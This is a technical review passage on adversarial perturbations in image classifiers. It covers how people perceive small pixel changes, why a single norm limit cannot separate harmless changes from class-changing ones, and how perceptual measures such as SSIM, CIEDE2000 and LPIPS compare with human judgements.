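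Reznik and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier findings by noting that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to natural images. A robust network can therefore share some of people's sensitivities, which an attack can exploit, even though its category boundaries differ from theirs. The study used generated pictures rather than slightly perturbed photographs, so it doesn't measure how often people change their labels at 4/255.

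### The weaker influence of other perturbations

Perturbations from networks without adversarial training can also influence people, but the effect is much smaller. In the experiment mentioned earlier with perturbations of 32/255, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ordinary networks together, after adding a layer that blurred the outer parts of each image as the eye does. They showed 38 people each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted further processing. People then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

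To check that the perturbations did more than make the picture harder to see, the researchers also turned some of them upside down before adding them. The inverted perturbations kept the size and general appearance of the noise but no longer matched the photograph, and they changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the inverted ones. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an image of an airplane perturbed towards "dog". With a slightly larger perturbation of 40/255, people chose the class favoured by the attack more often than chance.

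Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase in mistakes at 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment with the same design and number of people. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations fooled their test networks 57% to 89% of the time. The effect on people is also much smaller than the one Gaziv and colleagues found with robust networks, even though the limit of 32/255 is larger than their average change of about 20/255 per value. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including their norms and display times, so Gaziv and colleagues' own comparison is still the best evidence that the choice of network matters.

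Some of the effect remains when people can look at the image for as long as they like. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the inverted one. They acknowledge that a perturbation of 32/255 may simply hide details that distinguish the two animals.

They therefore ran further experiments with smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. In one, people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. The original photograph gave no reason to prefer either copy, so even a slight influence from the perturbations could affect the answer. People's choices depended on which question they were asked, so they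 were not simply choosing the less distorted copy.

With perturbations of 2/255, people chose the copy favoured by the attack 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with perturbation size, but averaged over all sizes, they chose the favoured copy about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The experiment could detect such a small effect because it had 389 participants.

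The forced choice measures a slight resemblance to another class, and doesn't show that people saw a cat in the omelette. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to name the object in single images, participants made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' study instead measures whether people still recognise the original class. A perturbation of 8/255 can therefore influence a forced choice without changing the label.

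The type of network also affected the strength of the resemblance. In a final experiment at 16/255, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with those from a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts of an image directly. In about 60% to 63% of trials, people chose the self-attention version as looking more like the target class. Its perturbations had stronger edges and appeared to follow the outlines in the photograph. People also tended to choose whichever perturbation had the stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

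## Why one limit is too small for some changes and too large for others

When a perturbation within the limit turns a horse into a dog, a classifier trained to ignore changes of that size can be expected to still answer "horse", which is wrong even though the training worked as intended. A smaller limit would avoid this error but leave the classifier unprotected against larger changes that people consider harmless. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no limit avoids both problems as long as people's ranking of changes differs from the ranking by pixel distance.

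### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

Tramèr and colleagues define two opposite errors. Both start from an image x that the classifier F labels correctly and a perturbation no larger than ε. Both also use the labelling oracle O, in practice a group of people. The classifier is excessively sensitive if its answer changes but people's label stays the same:

F(x′) ≠ F(x), while O(x′) = O(x).

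It is excessively invariant if people's label changes but its answer stays the same:

F(x′) = F(x), while O(x′) ≠ O(x).

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a network's excessive sensitivity. A network can also be excessively invariant, as when it still classifies a digit as a 3 after changes to 20 pixels have turned it into a 5. An altered image demonstrates excessive invariance only if people see another class in it, so an unreadable image doesn't count.

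Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that always outputs the same label, such as "3". No perturbation can change its output, so ordinary attacks on the 3s never succeed. But it misclassifies every 3 that someone redraws as another digit.

### Where a limit fails

For each image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people see another class:

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is a class other than O(x) }.

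A distance D is aligned with people's labels if, for every image x, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. In symbols, D(x, x₁) < D(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), where O(x) is the label people give x.

The L0 norm isn't aligned in this sense. Tramèr and colleagues' 3 became a 5 when 20 pixels changed, so its ε* is at most 20. Suppose people can still read the same 3 with 32 scattered specks on it, as they usually could with JSMA's digits. Under the L0 norm, the harmless specks are then a larger change than the one that turned the 3 into a 5. The table shows what happens to a classifier whose output never changes within the limit.

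| Limit (pixels changed) | 32 specks, people still see a 3 | 20 well-placed pixels, people see a 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | outside the limit, so the answer may be wrong | outside the limit, so the answer may be right |
| 25 | outside the limit, so the answer may be wrong | inside the limit, so the answer must be "3", which is wrong |
| 32 | inside the limit, so the answer must be "3", which is right | inside the limit, so the answer must be "3", which is wrong |

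No row guarantees the right answer in both columns, and a limit of 25 is too small for the specks and too large for the new stroke. Below ε*, the classifier may still read the speckled digit correctly, but its robustness doesn't guarantee it. Above ε*, a fully robust classifier must misread the 5.

### Why an aligned distance is hard to build

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance, which would remedy the problem, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Suppose someone has an aligned distance for digits. They choose one example image of each digit and measure the distance from a new image to each example. If the new image is a 7, it must be closer to the example 7 than to the other nine, because the distance is aligned. Picking the nearest example therefore labels every readable image correctly.

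The proof also works in reverse. Given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned, but it doesn't measure whether a person would notice a change, because a clean 3 and a badly damaged but readable 3 are at distance 0.

Alignment is a demanding requirement because it covers all images of a class, not just altered copies of one image. Pixel norms don't meet it even without an attack. A 1 might be drawn as a vertical stroke two pixels wide and 20 tall. Moving the stroke two pixels to the side changes 80 pixels but leaves it a 1, while adding an eight-pixel bar at the top may turn it into a 7.

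The proof doesn't rule out a distance that meets a weaker requirement, that every unnoticeable change be smaller than every class-changing one. Such a distance would need to predict visibility but not recognise digits. A limit based on it could cover all unnoticeable changes without forcing wrong answers, though it might still exclude visible but harmless changes, such as the specks.

### Forty people relabel altered digits

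Tramèr and colleagues needed perturbations close to ε* to find out how often labels change within the usual limits. A direct search would require people to label every candidate, so they used other digits in the dataset as a guide. For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted, slanted and resized training images of other digits to match it, then picked the closest one.

For the L0 version, the program marked the pixels that differed by more than half the range and grouped them into clusters. It tried different combinations of clusters and used a generative network to select the result that looked most like a real digit. This step halved the number of changed pixels. For example, when turning an 8 into a 3, the program could keep the changes that opened the loops and drop those that only altered the 3's tail. For the L∞ version, it moved each pixel towards the chosen digit by at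 most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new digit.

| Images | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, program | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, program | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
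| L∞ of 0.4, program | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful L0 changes altered 25.9 pixels on average, or about 3% of the image. JSMA could change far more, 112 pixels, and still leave most digits readable.

The jump from 26% to 88% for the hand-made digits is consistent with the shrinking gap between ink and background. At 0.4, the gap is so narrow that an original stroke and an added one can look almost equally strong.

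Two of the percentages may be too high. For the L0 images, the paper reports 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 out of 100. Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier account of the study gives 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100, although its table also says 55%. For the L∞ changes of 0.3, the earlier account gives 14 changed labels in its text but 21% in its table. The higher figures may include images where a new digit got the most votes but less than 70% of them. Both papers count the most common answer as the label when they test networks. If that explains the difference, the correct figures under the 70% rule are 48% and 14%.

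Each image also received few votes, only about five on average if the 40 people covered the full set of altered images. The results still show that label changes are common within these limits, especially at 0.4, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

### What robust networks do with the new digits

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the relabelled digits to several networks and counted how often each one's output matched people's new labels. Binary-ABS is a network by Schott and colleagues that rounds pixels to black or white. The second column gives accuracy under an ordinary attack, measured against the original labels.

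| Network | Ordinary attack, L∞ of 0.3 | Agrees with new label, L0 | Agrees, L∞ of 0.3 | Agrees, L∞ of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ of 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 of 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The networks that best resisted L∞ noise did worst on the L∞ examples. All the networks did better at 0.4 than at 0.3, probably because the larger change makes a network more likely to switch to the new digit. The network trained under an L2 limit had little resistance to L∞ noise but still agreed with people much less often than the ordinary network, so making more of one kind of error doesn't always mean making many fewer of the other.

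The comparison with an ordinary network depends on which one the researchers choose. In Jacobsen and colleagues' paper, the ordinary network agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 examples, slightly less than the network trained at an L∞ of 0.3 did. The defended networks' L0 scores are the same in both papers.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in a follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They tested one network design before and after adversarial training at 0.3, using Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made digits. Accuracy under the ordinary attack rose from 0% to 88.9%, while agreement with people on the hand-made digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

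Rauter and colleagues also trained a network on both kinds of altered digit at once. It scored 79.0% under the ordinary attack and 71.0% on the hand-made digits, a better balance than either of the other two networks, though it was not the best at either task. Ten people had to relabel 500 altered digits for this training because the program's labels were unreliable. Training an ordinary network on those unreliable labels reduced its accuracy on clean digits to 7.9%.

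### A correct proof about the wrong labels

Some defences are backed by a proof instead of a test. For 87% of MNIST's test digits, a network published by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 provably keeps the original label under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4.

On all 100 of the program's digits at 0.4, including those whose labels hadn't changed for people, this network gave the original label 96% of the time. Its labels matched people's on 63%, although the paper's introduction gives 60%. On the 50 hand-made digits, its labels matched people's on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

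These percentages follow almost directly from the human results. People changed their labels for 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with them on about 63% and 12%. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label stays right for every change within the limit. The 87% therefore measures how constant the network's answers are, which at a limit of 0.4 can be very different from how often they are right.

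### Why the training data allow it

A network trained to ignore class-changing perturbations still does well on ordinary test digits, partly because the altered digits are missing from the dataset. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L∞ distance between any two training images with different labels. If that distance is more than twice the limit, permitted changes can never turn two images from different classes into the same image, so a classifier can fit all the altered images without contradiction.

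| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Yang and colleagues prove that for data separated in this way, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to half the distance between classes. They conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

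Their conclusion is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' result because the two papers use different labels. Yang and colleagues' classifier applies the same nearest-neighbour rule as the proof about aligned distances, but with pixel distance, which isn't aligned. If a 3 is redrawn as a 5 within the limit, the classifier therefore still labels it "3", which is correct by the dataset's labels but wrong by people's. In CIFAR-10, the training photographs are far enough apart to allow a limit of about 27/255 by the dataset's labels, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that people's labels for some images had changed at 8/255.

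Tramèr and colleagues add that a larger dataset of the same kind might not help. MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and nearly binary, so even an unlimited number of them might never include a 5 with faint grey remains of a 3.

This explains how a network can fit its training data, but not why it also does well on new test digits. That requires the data to contain features that still predict the label after large changes but don't define it. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of pixels above 0.5 as an example. In MNIST, a high count is a fairly good sign of an 8, and noise of 0.4 barely affects the count. But a 1 drawn with a thick pen also has many bright pixels, and people still read it as a 1.

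They make the idea precise with an artificial task that has two classes, +1 and −1. In a simplified form, each input has two features:

- x₁ is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign alone determines the true class.
- x₂ is +1 or −1, and it matches the true class only slightly more often than chance in the wider world. In the cleaned dataset, it matches about 95% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is about 95% accurate on the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer, so it counts as accurate and extremely robust by the usual benchmark. Lowering both values by 0.6 changes an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 to x₁ = −0.1 and x₂ = 0.4. The true class changes to −1, but the classifier still answers +1.

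If the dataset included more inputs in which x₂ didn't match the class, the classifier would have to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar on MNIST by rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but with large limits they still did worse than an ordinary network.

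### A pineapple and noise of the same size

For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues give examples rather than an experiment. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one photograph, a change with an L2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, a change with a norm of 22. Beside each, they show the original photograph with random noise of the same norm. The bird and the crab are still easy to recognise through the noise, but any L2 limit that allows the noise also allows the animal to be replaced.

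This will probably happen whenever the object is small. Repainting a 20-by-20-pixel object so that each colour value changes by 0.5 gives an L2 norm of about 17. A change with the same norm, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, alters each value by only about 11/255.

Tramèr and colleagues call their noise imperceptible, but that word may be too strong. At 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 norm of 19 would be about 12/255 per value, and people noticed perturbations of that size in many of the detection studies. But the argument depends only on the noise leaving the label unchanged, which it clearly does.

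The examples also don't show that today's ImageNet limits are too large. The usual L∞ limit of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of at most 6.1 and rules out replacing a bird with a pineapple, because that changes some pixels by far more than 4/255. L∞ distance can also be misaligned with human perception, but the example Tramèr and colleagues cite uses a perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual limit. It gives a cat the look of a shower-curtain print, another ImageNet class, while random noise of the same size has no recognisable content.

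### Smaller limits and limits for each image

One response is to set ε below the smallest ε* in the dataset, so that no permitted change alters a label. This removes the forced errors but leaves the network unprotected against a larger number of harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues also found that it may not remove excessive invariance. They trained networks of one design at L∞ limits from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on digits that had been changed so that people would label them differently. The networks agreed with people less often as the training limit rose, and even those trained at limits below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one.

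The altered digits were at distances of 0.3 and 0.4, so the networks trained at small limits had not been trained to ignore changes of that size. Their invariance still extended beyond the training limit, although their resistance to noise did not. For example, a network trained at 0.2 was only 6% accurate under an ordinary attack at 0.3, but it was more invariant than the undefended network to class-changing perturbations of the same size. These comparisons used a few dozen MNIST digits, and nobody appears to have repeated them on photographs.

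Another reply is to give each image its own limit. Jacobsen and colleagues noticed that some pairs of digits are easier than others to turn into each other, which makes a single limit for the whole dataset hard to justify. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) suggest that contrast is an important factor in photographs. In their CIFAR-10 examples, low-contrast objects turned into something else at limits where high-contrast objects remained recognisable. They judged this by eye and did not test it on other people.

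Even a limit set exactly at ε*(x) for each image would exclude the 3 with 32 specks, though it would cover every change too small to alter the label. Including the specks but not the new stroke would take a separate limit for each direction of change. Setting those limits would require knowing what people see in each altered image, which is the classification task again.

Addepalli and colleagues instead keep one large limit but vary the answer the network is trained to give within it. They regard CIFAR-10 perturbations of 8/255 as imperceptible, and those of 16/255 as a mixture of harmless and label-changing ones. Standard adversarial training requires the original label for all of them. When the researchers raised its limit from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 81% to 65%. They attribute the drop to labels that conflict with what the image shows, such as "frog"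 for a frog that now looks partly like a deer. Larger perturbations are also harder to resist in general, so this conflict may explain only part of the drop.

Their method alternates between two kinds of training image. In one, the attack must keep the LPIPS distance from the original small, and the network learns to give the same answer as it does for the original. In the other, the attack has no such restriction, and the network learns an answer partway between the one it gives for the original and the one it gives for a strongly altered copy. An image that has begun to look like a deer can then get an answer that is partly "deer".

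Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 85%, the same as for a strong earlier method on the same network design. Accuracy under attack rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 30.9% to 35.3% at 16/255. The researchers considered the kind of attack used at 16/255 unlikely to change what people see. But the method uses the network's own answers in place of people's, and the tests used the original labels, so the results show better robustness but don't establish that the network's answers match people's when an image's label should change.

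### Invariance far from the original image

Adversarial training can make a network more invariant near real images and less invariant elsewhere. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was confident that it showed, say, a cat, and repeated this many times. They then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied:

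dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along each direction. If n directions have equal variance and the others have none, the result is n.

The set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was confident about had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. This set included a vast range of images that look like noise to people. For the most robust networks, the figure fell to about 250 dimensions, and a few of the images began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

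Tramèr and colleagues tested digits close to real ones, while Salvatore and colleagues searched the whole space of possible images, so their results don't contradict each other. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the improvement. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly, so the threshold excludes many images they would still classify as cats.

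Adversarial training brought no improvement in a different test. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* describes an attack that changes a CIFAR-10 photograph by at least a chosen L2 distance while keeping the network's answer the same. It succeeded on every image even against an adversarially trained network. The paper uses computer stand-ins for human answers, but it also reports a pilot in which five people judged images made with an ordinary network. At an L2 norm of 16, about nine times the largest L2 norm possible under a limit of 8/255, they named 8% of the images correctly and chose "cannot tell" for 83%. Most of these images fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition of excessive invariance, because people saw no new class in them.

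On ImageNet, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional networks trained to resist small L∞ changes and found no significant correlation between accuracy under attack and agreement with people on the generated pictures. The disagreement extended beyond ambiguous pictures, since the four networks that the pictures targeted did no better on those that all ten viewers labelled the same way, agreeing with the viewers only 45% to 55% of the time.

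## Measures built to follow human perception, and large changes meant to pass unnoticed

Changes with equal pixel norms can look very different, so researchers have looked for measures that better match human vision. Some of these measures compare local structure or colour, and others compare a neural network's internal responses to two pictures. Other researchers have designed attacks that make large changes meant to look natural. Tests with people have exposed weaknesses in both approaches.

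### Structural similarity

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced structural similarity (SSIM) in 2004 to judge the quality of degraded pictures. The calculation moves a small window, usually 11 pixels wide, across both images and compares the contents. Let μ and μ′ be the average pixel values in the two windows, σ² and σ′² their variances, and c the covariance, which shows how far the two sets of values rise and fall together. The score for the window is

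SSIM = [ (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁) ] · [ (2c + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂) ].

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, normally 0.0001 and 0.0009, that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the picture's score is the average over all windows.

The table applies the formula to changes of 8/255 in three invented windows. The noise raises half the values and lowers the other half, with no relation to the texture.

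| Window | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Rough texture (average 0.5, standard deviation 0.1) | noise | 0.96 |
| Flat mid-grey | noise | 0.48 |
| Flat mid-grey | every value raised | 0.998 |

The first two rows show that SSIM includes a form of contrast masking, since the same noise lowers the score much less in texture than on a flat area. The third row shows the bias towards fine detail that Mantiuk found, because a uniform pale patch barely lowers the score, although people may see it more easily than fine noise of the same size.

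SSIM is usually calculated from brightness alone, so it misses colour changes that leave brightness constant. It also compares pixels at the same position, so moving an object slightly can lower the score even if nobody would notice.

### Colour difference

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours, published by the International Commission on Illumination. It first converts each colour into lightness L, chroma C (the strength of the colour) and hue H. In standard viewing conditions, the difference is

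ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H) ].

The S terms reduce the differences in parts of the colour range where people are less sensitive, and R corrects a distortion among blues. A ΔE of about 1 is the smallest difference people can see between two large, uniform patches side by side.

Raising all three channels of mid-grey by 8/255 gives a ΔE of about 3. Raising only blue by the same amount gives about 4.5, and raising only green gives about 7. All three changes have the same L∞ norm, but the single-channel changes have a higher ΔE because they add a tint.

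Zhao, Liu and Larson used the formula in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (2020). Their attack calculates ΔE at every pixel and keeps the L2 norm of those values small. It can therefore make larger changes to pixel values where the colour shift is hard to see.

The formula treats each pixel as if it were a large patch. It ignores surrounding texture, and scattered dots get the same total as a solid patch of equal area. For fine noise, it can even misrank how visible changes are. Blue noise may be harder to see than grey noise with a lower ΔE, because blue noise barely alters brightness and the eye blends fine colour detail.

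### Distances from a neural network

LPIPS, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares how a neural network trained to classify images responds to two pictures. Each layer of the network has many features, such as detectors for edges or textures, that each produce a number at every position in the picture. At each position, LPIPS scales each picture's list of numbers to length 1, so that only their proportions matter, and then compares the two lists.

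The original version also weights the features to fit human similarity judgements. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a version without these weights. They divide the scaled responses of each layer by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height, and join all the layers into one long list φ(x). The distance is then

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The scaling can produce something like contrast masking. Suppose two features have responses of 3 and 4 on a busy texture, and a perturbation raises the first to 3.3. The scaled responses move from (0.60, 0.80) to about (0.64, 0.77), a distance of 0.05. On a nearly flat area, the original responses might be 0.03 and 0.04. Raising the first by the same 0.3 moves the scaled responses from (0.60, 0.80) to about (0.99, 0.12), a distance of 0.79.

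Deeper layers respond to larger areas of the picture, so LPIPS can also detect broad patterns that a pixel norm would miss. But it depends on the features the network learned, and a classifier need not learn features that don't help distinguish its classes.

### Two tests against people's judgements

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested 15 image-quality measures and three pixel norms in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. Under controlled laboratory lighting, 18 people compared each altered picture with its original and rated the change from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

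The table shows how well some of the measures agreed with the average ratings. The rank correlation shows how closely the order of the pictures under a measure matched the order from people's ratings. For the linear correlation, Fezza and colleagues first fitted a curve relating each measure to the ratings.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
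| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| FSIMc, which includes colour | 0.900 | 0.944 |
| FSIM, the same measure without colour | 0.891 | 0.943 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that measures based on human vision are a good replacement for pixel norms. The rank correlations don't support this for L2, because only MAD, which treats faint distortions differently from obvious ones, ranked the images better than L2 did. PSNR, which came second, is the L2 norm on another scale, so the two have the same rank correlation. PSNR's higher linear correlation must come from a better-fitting curve.

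High correlations are also easy to achieve when the perturbations range from imperceptible to very annoying, because almost any measure that grows with the strength of an attack will put most pictures in roughly the right order. L2 failed Sen and colleagues' harder test, in which all the changes were just noticeable. Fezza and colleagues' results do still show how little an L∞ value indicates when the attacks differ.

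LPIPS was not among their 15 measures. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on Mechanical Turk, using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and seven attacks at three strengths each. Five of the attacks already existed. One had an L∞ limit, one had an L2 limit, one distorted the picture's geometry, one recoloured it and one altered its JPEG compression data. The researchers designed the other two to stay within an LPIPS limit.

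In each trial, a participant saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other picture for a second. They then said whether the two were the same or different. Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 answers for 2,800 pairs, and people called only 4.1% of the identical pairs different.

The correlation between LPIPS and the share of "different" answers was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet. It was almost as high with another network, ResNet-50. Even a network with random weights gave a higher correlation than L2, so part of LPIPS's advantage must come from how such networks combine neighbouring pixels, not from what they have learned.

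### Why a high correlation can hide errors on single pictures

Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the 0.94 correlation from averages. For each attack and strength, they compared the average LPIPS distance over all the pictures with the share of "different" answers for those pictures. Seven attacks at three strengths gave them only 21 points to correlate.

Averaging can remove most of the errors on individual pictures. Suppose that visibility varies between the 21 sets with a standard deviation of 1, and that LPIPS adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 to each picture. The correlation for single pictures is then

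1 / √(1 + 3²) = 0.32.

With about 133 pictures in each set, the errors in the averages are much smaller, and the correlation between sets rises to

1 / √(1 + 3²/133) = 0.97.

LPIPS could therefore be good at predicting which attack people notice more often but poor at predicting whether they will notice the change in a particular photograph. The real error on individual photographs may be smaller than in this example.

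Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures, including SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR, with human ratings of individual pictures altered by six attacks that make large changes. For one attack, the best measure's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46, and SSIM's was only 0.07. For each of the other five attacks, the best correlation was below 0.3.

The study's design explains some of the gap between these results and the 0.94. Three of the attacks averaged only about two ratings per picture, which leaves a lot of chance variation that no measure could predict. But a fourth attack had about ten ratings per picture, and its best correlation was only 0.10. Each correlation also covers a single attack, whose pictures probably vary less in visibility than those in the other two studies. The participants also judged whether a picture looked altered without seeing the original, whereas the measures compare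 the two. A natural-looking new colour can therefore be far from the original without raising suspicion.

A high correlation also doesn't set a threshold. *RAID* reports the following averages for its attacked pictures, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| L∞ limit | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 |

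Both measures show more distortion as the limit rises, but the scores don't indicate when people start to notice it, so the paper doesn't call even its smallest perturbations imperceptible.

Researchers also can't simply reuse a threshold from another study, because versions of LPIPS use different scales. The original sums weighted squared differences, while Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights and take a square root. Even with identical weights, a score of 0.09 on the squared scale would become 0.3 after the square root.

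### Attacks on the measures themselves

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that all neural perceptual distances are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They share this weakness with the classifiers they are supposed to help protect. An attacker can follow the gradient of the distance, instead of the gradient of the classifier's error, to look for a change that is obvious to people but barely changes the network's features. Such a change would stay within an LPIPS limit. The attacker could also give two nearly identical pictures a large distance.

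A measure that correlates well with human perception on existing attacks may therefore stop doing so once attackers optimise against it. Laidlaw and colleagues partly tested this, since two of their seven attacks searched for the most damaging perturbation within an LPIPS limit. But neither attack was designed to be as visible as possible at a given LPIPS, which would be a harder test.

The measure can still be useful for training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network against perturbations within an LPIPS limit, then tested it on the five existing attacks, none of which were used in training. A picture counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks.

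| Limit used in training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy against all five attacks | Accuracy against the strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The LPIPS limit gave much broader protection because the different kinds of change had similar LPIPS distances. Their pixel distances varied so much that a pixel limit large enough to cover all of them would have been too large to train with. But accuracy was lower on unaltered photographs, and lower than the L∞-trained network's on L∞ attacks (45.0% against 55.7%). Even the LPIPS-trained network had almost no resistance to an attack that used the full LPIPS limit (last column).

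### Using these measures on digits

Both studies tested people only on ImageNet photographs, and the formulas give odd results on MNIST. If an SSIM window contains only black background and noise raises half of its pixels by 0.3, the score falls to 0.0002. If ink covers a fifth of the window and the noise changes half of the ink and half of the background, the score is 0.80. The strong contrast of the stroke makes the formula less sensitive to the noise, even though the background next to the stroke is as flat as in the first window.

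The usual window is more than a third as wide as an MNIST image, so a digit's score depends a lot on how many windows miss its strokes. A thin 1 leaves more windows empty than a wide 0, so it would tend to score lower for the same noise.

SSIM also depends on the constants C₁ and C₂. Noise of 8/255 on a black background gives an SSIM of 0.23 with their usual values, but 0.78 if both are ten times larger. Luo and colleagues' texture formula had a similar problem with flat backgrounds.

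CIEDE2000 gives a ΔE of about 22 for a background pixel raised from black to 0.3. This correctly suggests that people can see the change if it covers a reasonably large area, but ΔE doesn't measure whether they can still read the digit. The formula's corrections for hue and chroma also have no effect on grey images.

A more basic difficulty with LPIPS is that the standard AlexNet is designed for larger images. Its first layer uses filters 11 pixels wide and moves them four pixels at a time, so a digit of 28 by 28 pixels produces a grid of only about 6 by 6 responses, which shrinks to nothing before the last layers. To get an LPIPS score for a digit, one must enlarge the image or use another network, and either choice changes the score. The network was also trained on colour photographs, which contain few white strokes on black.

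The human evidence is indirect even for CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues set LPIPS limits for CIFAR-10 using a separate AlexNet trained on that dataset, but didn't test those distances on people. An LPIPS or SSIM score therefore can't establish how visible noise at 0.3 on MNIST is compared with noise at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Judging a change by its direction

Muthukumar and colleagues measure something other than visibility. Their projected displacement estimates how far a perturbation moves an image towards another class. They begin with training images from other classes and calculate the direction u from the original image x to each of them. The score of a perturbation δ is

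PD(x, δ) = max over u of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) ].

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the component of the perturbation along u, and g(x, u) is half the distance from x to the training image in that direction. A score of 1 means the perturbation goes halfway to an image of another class. Changes that point away from every other class score zero.

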